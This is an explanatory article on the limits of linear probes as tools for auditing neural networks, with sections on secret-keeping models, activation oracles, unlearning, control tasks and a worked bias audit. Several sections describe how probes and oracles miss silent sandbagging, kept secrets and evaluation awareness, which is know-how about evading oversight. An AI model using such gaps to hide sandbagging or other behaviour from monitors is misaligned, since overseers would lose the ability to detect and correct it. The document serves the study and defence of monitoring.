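The researcher trained the model to follow the rule on 100,000 examples using LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. On 4,096 test prompts the model made 57 mistakes, and in 56 of them it said the word when it should not have. Before and after this training, and during the second round of training, on ordinary answers, the researcher fitted new linear probes to the residual stream at the first token of the model's turn, using 1,000 prompts to fit each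 probe and 500 others to test it.

| Stage | Probe accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 74% | 24 |
| After learning the rule | 100% | 13 |
| After the word had disappeared | about 90% | 16 |
| After 10,000 ordinary examples | about 85% | 13 |

Learning the rule raised the probe's accuracy by 26 points. About 16 of those points remained after the behaviour had disappeared, and about 11 remained at the end.

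The researcher was unsure how to interpret these numbers. If accuracy had stayed at 100%, the model would clearly still have been computing the rule. 90% accuracy could mean that it still computed the whole tree but represented the result more weakly, or that it computed only some of the branches. The researcher also probed for individual attributes and branches, but the results were messy, and the researcher describes the experiment as mostly uninformative and its design as weak.

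The baseline is also doubtful, since a probe for gender was already 100% accurate at several layers of the original model. Made-up attributes, such as random ID numbers, would have given a cleaner baseline. The researcher also trained the rule into the model deliberately, whereas the more worrying case is a model that picks up an unwanted rule by itself.

A quick side test found the same difference between what probes detected and what the model output, without any fine-tuning. The researcher asked a model for the median of a list of numbers, and in some prompts added that the answer would help with a harmful plan. The model refused those requests, but probes detected the correct answer about as well as when it complied.

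### Two rates of forgetting

The drop from 90% to 85% suggests that the internal signal was also fading, but more slowly than the behaviour. Luo and colleagues measured both rates in a setting where they knew every rule the model had to learn.

Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar that generates a sequence of 16 tokens as a tree. One symbol expands into a pair of symbols, and each of those expands into another pair, through four levels. The main experiment used 24 symbols, each of which could expand into any of six pairs, which are in effect synonyms. No two symbols shared a pair, so the tokens determine the whole tree. The researchers trained a 12.6-million-parameter network to predict the next token, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol.

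To measure behaviour, they had the network write sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. This rate fell from about half to almost zero. To measure representation, they replaced a permitted pair in an input with a deleted synonym and compared the network's activations before and after. A similarity close to 1 means the network treats the two pairs as the same symbol.

They also trained linear probes to identify a symbol, using only sequences with permitted pairs, and tested them on sequences where that symbol used a deleted pair. Chance accuracy was about 4%. They trained new probes at every checkpoint, but never on deleted rules, so a fall in accuracy shows that the network no longer represents the synonyms alike. A probe trained on the deleted rules might still identify the symbol.

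#### Steady pushes and random drift

The number of fine-tuning steps before each change depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step:

$$t_{\text{behaviour}} \propto \frac{k^{\ell/2}}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{representation}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Here *k* is the number of pairs kept for each symbol, and ℓ is the rule's level in the tree, counted from the bottom. The formula for representation describes only how its timescale changes with the learning rate.

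The difference comes from how weights move during training. Luo and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that changes each weight by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. In *t* steps, a weight moves η*t* if every step goes the same way, but typically only η√*t* if the steps go in random directions. With η = 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.1 takes 1,000 steps in the same direction or about a million random ones. Fine-tuning consistently pushes weights in directions that make the model less likely to write the deleted rules, but on this account it puts no consistent pressure on the rules' representation, which degrades only through random drift.

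Both formulas fitted the results at three learning rates. Tripling the learning rate made the behaviour disappear about three times as fast and the representation about nine times as fast.

Luo and colleagues then changed the loss so that it ignored any token the network had already made very unlikely. This removed the pressure to suppress the deleted rules further, and their use levelled off at a low rate. The representation still decayed as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. When they instead pulled the weights back towards their values before fine-tuning, a strong enough pull kept the probes close to 100% accurate for the whole run, although the network still stopped writing the deleted rules. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights towards zero, could destroy the representation sooner. Training settings that barely affect the behaviour can therefore affect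 how long a probe keeps succeeding.

With three pairs kept, the factor *k*^(ℓ/2) means that rules one level higher take about 1.7 times as long to suppress. Higher-level rules correlate more weakly with any single token, so the training signal is smaller. Luo and colleagues derive the formula from a simplified linear model whose assumptions hold only for the lowest level, and they do not explain why it also fits higher levels.

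#### What the network could still do

The network also kept using the deleted rules to process its input, though it no longer produced them in its output. When a sequence contained the rules but its correct continuation did not, the network predicted the continuation almost as well as possible until the representation began to decay.

Retraining on the full grammar gave a similar picture. After the behaviour had disappeared but before the representation had, the network relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network could learn them. Once the representation had gone, it kept this advantage only for the top level. Relearning had already begun to slow while probe accuracy was still near 100%, however, so a good probe score does not mean that a behaviour will return easily. (This test used a single training run.)

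The gap between losing the behaviour and losing the representation was shorter in natural language. Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on mixed English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, and its representation of French sentences deteriorated only after that. A model retrained after 100 steps of English-only fine-tuning recovered its French almost at once, but after 1,000 steps it needed almost as much training as a model that had never seen French. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's family of programming models, on one style of code formatting produced a similar gap only in some cases.

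### How drift defeats a fixed probe

Drift can ruin a fixed probe even if it destroys no information at all. Suppose the two classes of a balanced concept lie three standard deviations apart along some direction, with equal noise in every direction. A probe along that direction is Φ(1.5), or 93%, accurate, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If fine-tuning turns the direction through an angle θ without moving the midpoint between the classes, the fixed probe's accuracy becomes

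$$\Phi(1.5\cos\theta)$$

This is 77% at 60 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees. A fresh probe would be 93% accurate throughout.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, measured how much of a fixed probe's loss they could reverse. They trained image classifiers on one set of classes and then on another. In one experiment, ordinary training on the second set reduced the network's accuracy on the first from 93.3% to 66.9%. Using images from the first set, they fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones:

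$$\min_{W,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W h_{\text{new}}(x) + b - h_{\text{old}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Applying the old probes to the mapped activations restored most of the lost accuracy. A linear map followed by a linear probe is a linear probe on the new activations, so the best fresh linear probe could achieve at least the restored accuracy. Fitting the map requires no concept labels, only the activations of both networks on the same images.

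Recovery was almost complete for networks trained to keep their old outputs while learning the new classes. It was incomplete for the other training methods, and under some of them it worsened as the network learned more tasks. A simple nonlinear map did not help significantly, so some information had either been lost or become too hard to read in this way.

Filus and colleagues also tracked finer features, identified with sparse autoencoders. Many features that seemed to have disappeared became active again after the linear map, and new classifiers could detect the others to varying degrees. No feature met their definition of "lost", but a feature counted as lost only if a classifier never detected it correctly. The evidence also comes from small image networks, not language models.

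Networks that behave alike can represent the same classes differently. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of digit classifiers on the same material in different orders, then gave both the same further training. The two networks ended with similar accuracy but measurably different activations. Newly trained linear probes were 1.0 point more accurate on one network than on the other with 25 labelled examples per class, but only 0.09 points more accurate with 500. A gap in accuracy between newly trained probes can therefore partly reflect how many labels each one needs.

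A direction can also stay the same while its effect on the model's behaviour changes. *a necessity check for linear safety probes* quotes Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, which found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the fine-tuning that follows a model's initial training on text. A fixed probe could then still detect a feature whose influence on behaviour had changed.

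### Models that keep a word secret

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned 20 copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to keep a word secret ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). Half the copies learned to give clues without saying the word, and the other half learned to refuse attempts to extract it.

Linear probes on the models' activations identified each copy's secret word, or identified the original model, with over 98% accuracy at every layer tested, compared with 16.7% by chance. The probes succeeded even when the answer was a fixed phrase such as "I understand", or when the question was unrelated to the secret word, such as "What is 15 times 27?"

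These scores may exaggerate how clearly the activations encode the word. Examples from all 20 copies appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could learn to recognise each copy by its quirks and memorise the word that went with it, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge. They also trained probes on copies fine-tuned in one way and tested them on copies fine-tuned in another, and report that the probes transferred across many conditions. But copies with the same word shared much of their training data, which could have given them similar quirks.

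Bersia and Gaintseva averaged the difference between a fine-tuned copy's activations and the original model's, then used the model's output layer to score every token in the vocabulary against that average. The secret word ranked high when copies trained to give clues were doing so. For copies trained to refuse, it sometimes ranked no better than it would with shuffled labels. The evidence about the word itself is therefore strongest for copies whose behaviour still depended on it, since a good clue has to be based on the word.

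#### A reader with a blind spot

Bersia and Gaintseva were mainly interested in activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions, in ordinary language, about another model's activations. They found that an oracle trained on the activations of a secret-keeping copy became worse at reading that copy's secret, although they had expected it to become especially good at this.

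For clue-giving copies trained only on secret-word data, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret. This weakness was specific to the secret word rather than to the copy. When a model kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, an oracle trained on "leaf" gave a much higher probability to "moon" than to "leaf", and an oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. The differences were smaller for copies that refused.

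In such an oracle, the probe succeeds although the behaviour has gone. Linear probes on the oracles' late layers identified the secret word with about 93% accuracy while the oracles read clue-giving prompts, compared with 94% in the oracle trained on the original model and 20% for chance. But when Bersia and Gaintseva applied an oracle's output layer to its late activations, the median rank of "leaf" fell from 3 in the original oracle to 8,788 in the one trained on "leaf". Removing the fine-tuned weights from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word's probability, so the failure arose between representing the word and outputting it.

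The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because the secret was present throughout its training and never helped it choose between answers. The experiments do not test this directly. Whatever the reason, an auditor who relied on the oracle's answers could conclude that a word was absent when an ordinary linear probe would have found it.

### Concepts forbidden by an instruction

A prompt can also suppress a concept without training. People told not to think of a white bear often think of it more. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, using 17 concepts and prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment. Do not mention white bear."

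None of the answers contained the forbidden words. The words appeared in 10.0% of answers when the prompt neither named nor prohibited the concept, and in 48.3% when it asked for the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati's analyses of suppression excluded answers that broke the prohibition, which may explain part of this drop.

The linear probes distinguished texts that contained a concept from similar texts that did not, with an average AUROC of 0.86 on the last token and 0.92 on an average over all tokens. When the probes were applied to activations from the prompts, the effect on the all-token average was largest at layer 1. There, the probe gave the concept an average probability of 0.79 when the prompt prohibited it, 0.76 when the prompt asked for it and 0.16 when the prompt did neither.

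Much of this may show only that the model had read the instruction. "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear", and a probe that averages over all tokens will pick them up, especially at layer 1, where the model has done little processing. On the last token, the effect peaked in the first four layers and then faded when the prompt told the model not to mention the concept, but it persisted when the prompt asked for the concept.

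Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore also tried prohibitions that described the concept without naming it, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The probes still detected the concept, and the difference from the neutral prompts was largest at the last layer. This result is harder to explain by matching words, but a good description still tells the model which concept to avoid.

The forbidden concepts had little effect on what the model wrote. Answers to prompts that prohibited a concept were slightly closer in meaning to it than answers to neutral prompts, by 0.012 on a similarity scale (95% interval 0.003 to 0.021). The white-bear rebound did not appear consistently, since probe scores were generally highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when it prohibited the concept, and much lower when it did neither. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not intervene on the activations,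 so their results do not show whether the model needs the representation to avoid the word.

### Misbehaviour that the probe misses

In all these cases the probe detected information that the model's behaviour did not show. Probes can also miss a behaviour that is plainly happening, which matters more to anyone using them as monitors. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* describes tests on three kinds of misbehaviour: sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias.

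A model that sandbags often leaves evidence in the text. Its instructions may tell it to do badly, or its written reasoning may mention the plan. Removing such passages from what the probes could read lowered their AUROC by between 0.08 and 0.38, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to misbehave without ever putting the behaviour into words:

| | Probe AUROC, unfiltered text | Probe AUROC, models that never mention the behaviour |
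|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The probe scored 0.51 on the silent sandbagging models, no better than chance. If the probe learned to detect statements about sandbagging, this score shows that those statements are missing, but it is weak evidence about whether the activations represent sandbagging in some other way.

There may also be no general representation of sandbagging to find. A model trained to give wrong answers to chemistry questions needs only to recognise chemistry to produce that behaviour. The bottleneck argument shows that the activations contain whatever information the outputs reveal, but not that they represent an intention to do badly.

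#### Probes that count keywords

Other studies have found probes that rely on surface features of the text. *The Illusion of Intent* examines probes that detect malicious requests. These probes can be near-perfect even on datasets they were not trained on, but when the researchers removed the most predictive words, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models.

An AUROC below 0.10 is much worse than chance, and reversing the probe's answers would give one above 0.90. The edited malicious and harmless requests therefore still differed systematically, but the probe usually ranked them in the wrong order, possibly because the editing left the malicious requests with fewer suspicious words than the harmless ones. The result is strong evidence that the probe had depended on those words, but it does not show that the models have no representation of intent.

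*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* raises the same problem for probes that seem to detect whether a model recognises it is being tested. Test questions usually have a distinctive format, so a probe trained to separate tests from ordinary use can succeed by detecting the format. When the researchers varied the prompts' format and purpose separately, the probes responded overwhelmingly to format and failed to generalise to free-form prompts.

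Without a suitable baseline, a probe may score highly only because the prompt contains the right words. The decision-tree experiment largely avoided this problem, because no single word revealed its cue and its baseline came from a model that had not yet learned the rule.

### Unlearning a topic

Unlearning aims to remove a model's knowledge of a topic while preserving its other abilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a method called CUT for unlearning that knowledge. A revised version of the paper replaced CUT with a related method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The formula and results below are for CUT.

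Ordinary fine-tuning rewards or penalises what a model writes, but CUT trains the activations directly. The researchers computed a direction *h* by subtracting the model's activations on a prompt that called it an expert in a topic from those on a prompt that called it a novice. They then trained the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_f) - (M_{\text{old}}(x_f) + c\,h)\big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_r) - M_{\text{old}}(x_r)\big\rVert^2$$

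Here *M* is the vector of activations at one chosen layer. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text *x_f* towards the novice direction, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text *x_r* close to their original values. The constant *c* sets the size of the push, and α sets the weight on preserving other abilities.

Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell close to chance, which was 25%, while a test of general knowledge changed much less:

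| | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

An unlearned model might still encode the correct answers even if it fails to give them. To check for this, the researchers trained new linear probes to pick the correct option from the unlearned models' activations, using half of the questions for training and the rest for testing. At every layer of both models, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. The paper concludes that CUT did more than superficially hide the knowledge.

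The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The method trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text away from their original values, so probing those activations tests something close to what the training targeted. As in the experiments on edited embeddings, a linear probe's failure also does not show that a nonlinear one would fail.

In most of the experiments described so far, the concept was a property of the input, such as an author's gender, and the probes tested whether the activations preserved it. Unlearning instead targets knowledge that the model has to retrieve from its weights, such as the answer to a factual question. A probe on the activations can show whether the model retrieved the answer for that prompt, but not whether the weights still store it. CUT updated the weights of only three layers and left the rest of the network unchanged.

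Later evaluations, including *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, found that several unlearned models, including one trained with RMU, appeared to retain knowledge they had been trained to forget. However, benchmark scores overstated how much knowledge remained.

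## Tests of the probe itself

A probe's score depends on the network, the probe's flexibility, the number of training examples and the labels it is trained to predict. A flexible probe can score well by memorising its training data or by computing the concept itself. A probe can score at chance because it had too few examples, or because its labels divide the inputs differently from the network.

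### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word in a text, and then gave the same kind of probe a meaningless task:

1. Assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. The word "love" might become a preposition, and it keeps that tag wherever it occurs.
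2. Train a new probe to predict the random tags from the same activations.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
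| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe does almost as well at predicting meaningless labels. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer helped, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

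Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. A linear probe was about as accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on a version with untrained layers (96.3%), but its selectivity was higher on the trained layer (31.4, compared with 20.6). This suggests that the probe relied less on recognising words when applied to the trained layer.

The random labels have to be designed to test for the shortcut the auditor is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within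 each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the shuffled control, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

High selectivity does not prove that the representation encodes the property, although a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes it to mean that. A probe for collapsed lungs that responds only to chest tubes would also be highly selective. Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. This probe learned 74.5% of the random tags, even though the paper's other tests had suggested that it was the probe least able to learn a task on its own. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the representation contributes nothing to learning random labels.

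A control task can also be useful when a probe is at chance. If the probe learns labels assigned to words at random but not the concept, its training procedure works and the activations still distinguish one word from another.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easiest to run, called the online code, they proceed as follows:

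1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe, which costs log₂ *K* bits per label if there are *K* possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the amount of data each time, until Bob has all the labels.

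The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(z_j \mid x_j)$$

where *t*ᵢ is the number of labels sent after block *i*, *S* is the number of blocks and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ labels. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples gives a short code. A probe that has to memorise gives a long one, even if it is very accurate by the end.

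Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a nonlinear probe on ELMo's word vectors, before the model has used any context. Accuracy was 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so by this measure the vectors seem to encode random tags better than parts of speech. This is probably because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, which is impossible to tell without context, whereas its random tag never changes. Online code length favoured the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Without a probe, the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of the ten probe designs, while code length did not rank them wrongly for any.

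Their other method, the variational code, charges directly for the probe's weights:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_j \log_2 p_\theta(z_j \mid x_j)$$

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and KL is the number of bits needed to specify the change. Training to minimise this total also removes units the probe does not need. On the word vectors, the probe kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, but 214 and 137 for the random ones.

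The online code is also informative when a probe's accuracy is near chance. Encoding a thousand balanced yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If the last blocks take fewer bits per label than the early ones, the probe had only begun to learn, and more data might raise its accuracy above chance.

### The dispute over nonlinear probes

Hewitt and Liang point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Suppose that in the earlier example, activation *a* records whether a text is in French and *b* records whether it is about sport. A nonlinear probe can tell perfectly whether the two match, even if the network never compares them. In BlueDot's puzzle network, however, a nonlinear probe's success did reflect a code that the network used, and the probe's score alone would not distinguish the two cases.

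Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. As with an in-training adversary, a probe's expected loss is never below *H*(*Z* | *X*), so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L_{\text{probe}}$$

The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, "the representation encodes the concept" and "the probe has learned the task" are not competing explanations, because the probe could not have learned the task from activations that lacked the information. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

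Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show how loose the bound can be. They trained 50 nonlinear probes for each estimate and kept the best. For English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors reduced this uncertainty to 0.23 bits, compared with 0.39 for word vectors that ignore context. In six of the eleven languages, however, BERT's vectors did no better than the context-free ones or did slightly worse. BERT's vectors cannot actually contain less information, because in principle one can recover the word itself from its BERT vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data. Mutual information is also hard to estimate for high-dimensional vectors, as *Bird's Eye* (2021) notes.

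Pimentel and colleagues also prove that if BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, a sentence's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, because a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from them. This is awkward for their own approach, because a perfect probe would measure a fact about the language and nothing about BERT. They accept that one representation can make information easier to extract than another. They do not try to define ease of extraction, but they mention the V-information of Xu and colleagues as a possible definition.

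The same argument applies to an encoder trained to hide an author's race. Unless it gives different tweets identical vectors, it keeps everything the tweets reveal about race, so removing that information completely is almost impossible. An auditor can still ask whether any probe of a given strength could find the concept. For that question, Pimentel and colleagues are right to prefer stronger probes, because a stronger probe's failure rules out more possibilities, and success on new inputs shows that the information is there.

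A nonlinear probe's success is much less informative about how the network uses the concept. A linear probe's success is slightly better evidence, because each unit in the next layer also starts with a weighted sum and could pick up the concept directly. But showing that the network does so requires an intervention.

### Othello-GPT and the wrong labels

A linear probe may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. The training data contained only lists of moves, not pictures or descriptions of the board. After training, the model continued a game with a legal move 99.99% of the time.

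Li and colleagues then used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did little better on the trained network than on an untrained one, where their best accuracy was 73.3%. Nonlinear probes did very well, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) uses the same network but changes the labels to show whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

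| Best accuracy at any layer | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | – | 99.6% |

The reason is the same as in the two-activation example. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is "mine" when the two match, so ownership is *m* = *ct*, and colour is *c* = *mt*. If the network stores *m* along a direction, black discs lie toward one end of it on black's turns and toward the other end on white's. Averaged over both players' turns, black and white discs have about the same position. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%, because about 53% of squares were empty. The linear probes scored close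 to that.

Training separate colour probes for black's turns and white's turns would also have solved the problem, because colour and ownership are equivalent when only one player's turns are considered. The nonlinear probes correctly showed that the network represented the board, but they made the representation look more complicated than it was. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers may project their own preconceptions onto a network by choosing labels that seem natural to people.

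Both teams also checked that the network used the board. They changed one square in the activations and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position. The nonlinear probe's edits, which adjusted the activations over several steps, reduced this to 0.12, and adding a "mine" or "yours" direction reduced it to 0.10.

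Later work supports the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports linear probe accuracies of 90.8% to 99.5% with the new labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found evidence of the board in seven language models.

### Readability lost in ordinary training

A concept can become hard for a probe to read even when nobody has tried to hide it. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) probed language models for "decision quality", which is whether a model's prediction of a token is worse than its confidence suggests.

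Carmichael first predicted each token's loss from the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the activation vector, then trained a linear probe to separate tokens with higher loss than predicted from those with lower loss. The test measures the rank correlation between the probe's score and the actual loss, controlling for those two quantities. Zero means the probe adds nothing to them. On GPT-2, the correlation was 0.51 before this correction and 0.29 after it, so much of what the probe detected was already visible in the model's output.

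The clearest evidence comes from the Pythia models, whose developers trained them on nearly the same data with the same general procedure. Six configurations had correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. Three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had correlations of only 0.100 to 0.106, and none of their layers had a much higher one. Nonlinear probes did not raise the correlation much either. In one of these models, it was 0.13 on held-out text with a linear probe and 0.17 with a nonlinear one.

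The 1.4-billion-parameter model lost the signal during training. Its correlation fell from 0.314 after 1,000 steps to 0.106 by the end, although the model became steadily better at predicting text. The correlation in a 1-billion-parameter model with 16 layers and 8 heads also dipped, but recovered to 0.246. Both models were trained on ordinary next-token prediction, without an adversary or any penalty on readable activations.

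A correlation of 0.10 is slightly above chance, since probes trained on shuffled labels averaged about zero. The cause of the low correlation is uncertain. No other Pythia size had 24 layers or 16 heads, so comparing sizes cannot separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, yet scored 0.313 and 0.093, so architecture alone does not determine the result. Still, a low correlation is poor evidence of deliberate hiding unless the auditor knows what ordinary training would have produced.

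### Statistical power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. A probe's power depends on how many examples it is trained on, how many it is tested on, and how many dimensions its input has.

Suppose two equally common classes have means Δ standard deviations apart in *d* dimensions, with independent noise of equal size in every direction. A simple linear probe estimates the difference between the means from *n* training examples. Each coordinate of that estimate has an error with variance 4/*n*, and the errors add up over *d* coordinates, so the expected accuracy on new examples is roughly

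$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 4d/n}}\right)$$

For Δ = 1, the best possible linear probe is 69% accurate:

| Training examples | 64 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 67% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 69% | 68% |

With 700 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, most of the signal is lost in estimating the direction. The formula for this loss is only a guide, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. On 300 balanced test examples, guessing scores between about 44% and 56% in 95% of cases, so a probe with a true accuracy of 54% would score above that range only about 30% of the time. Detecting a true accuracy of 54% with 80% power takes about 1,200 test examples, and detecting 52% takes about 4,900.

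Repeating the experiment does not reveal the problem. Carmichael varied the amount of training data for a Qwen model with 896 dimensions. Below 450 examples per dimension, or about 400,000 in all, the correlation was near the level Carmichael treats as undetectable. Above 600 per dimension, it rose to its normal value of about 0.21. The low estimates hardly varied between training runs, so they looked precise. (The Pythia models that lost the signal stayed low with ample data.)

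A null result needs a positive control, a case where the concept is known to be present and the same procedure should find it. The network before it was trained to hide the concept is a natural choice. An auditor can also plant a signal by adding a small vector to the activations of a random half of the examples, then shrink the vector until the probe no longer detects it. A null result can rule out only signals at least as large as the smallest one the probe detected. A planted vector tests only for linear signals, so a nonlinear probe needs a nonlinear test signal, such as two planted values that match under one label and differ under the other.

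### A worked audit

Suppose a company has trained a language model to shortlist job applicants while hiding their gender from an adversary. The audit examines a vector of 4,096 activations at the last token of one middle layer. A linear probe trained before that training now scores 51% on 300 balanced test applications. The figures below are invented but consistent with each other. The order of the tests matters because an early fault, such as bad labels, would make the later results meaningless.

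1. Test the behaviour. The auditor submits 5,000 applications twice, changing only the first name. The model shortlists 46% of the versions with male names and 38% of those with female names. Career history and other proxies are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain the gap. (Names also suggest age and ethnicity, so the auditor balances these.)
2. Run the same code and labels on the original model. The probe scores 88%, which makes wrong labels, misaligned tokens and programming errors unlikely.
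3. Train a fresh probe on more data. With 16,000 training and 4,000 test applications, and no first name in both sets, it scores 50.6%. This rules out drift as the explanation. Planted signals show that the procedure would usually have detected any linear signal that an ideal probe could read with 57% accuracy.
4. Try nonlinear probes of several sizes. The best scores 79%, and 50% when each first name gets a random gender label. The test names are new, so it cannot have memorised them. The information is present, in a form that a single linear probe misses. A failure here would have ruled out nonlinear codes simple enough to learn from 16,000 examples.
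5. Split the data and reconsider the labels. Separate linear probes score 80% on technical jobs and 78% on other jobs, with nearly opposite weights, much as colour in Othello-GPT reversed with the player's turn. Splitting by the shortlisting decision would test for conditional leakage in the same way. If no split had helped, that would have ruled out linear codes that depend on the variables tried.
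6. Intervene. The auditor copies the audited vector from each male-named version into the female-named one, and the shortlisting rate rises from 38% to 45%. Copying it from a version with a different female name leaves the rate at 38%, so the rise is not a side effect of patching. Most of the gap passes through this vector. If the rate had stayed at 38%, the likely explanations would have been copies at other positions or compensation by later layers, and the auditor would have moved on to the full cut.

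If the shortlisting gap between male and female names had persisted but every probe and split had failed, the full cut would still have to contain information about gender. That information might be in a linear signal too weak to detect. An 8-point gap lets someone guess gender from the decision with only 54% accuracy, and the fresh probe could not rule out accuracies below 57%. The model might also use a nonlinear code that is too hard to learn from 16,000 examples, a code that depends on a variable nobody tried, or a code split between positions so that no single vector reveals it.

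If the gap had also disappeared, the model might have lost the concept. Alternatively, it might still represent gender in a form that these probes cannot detect, and use it only for applications unlike the ones in the test.
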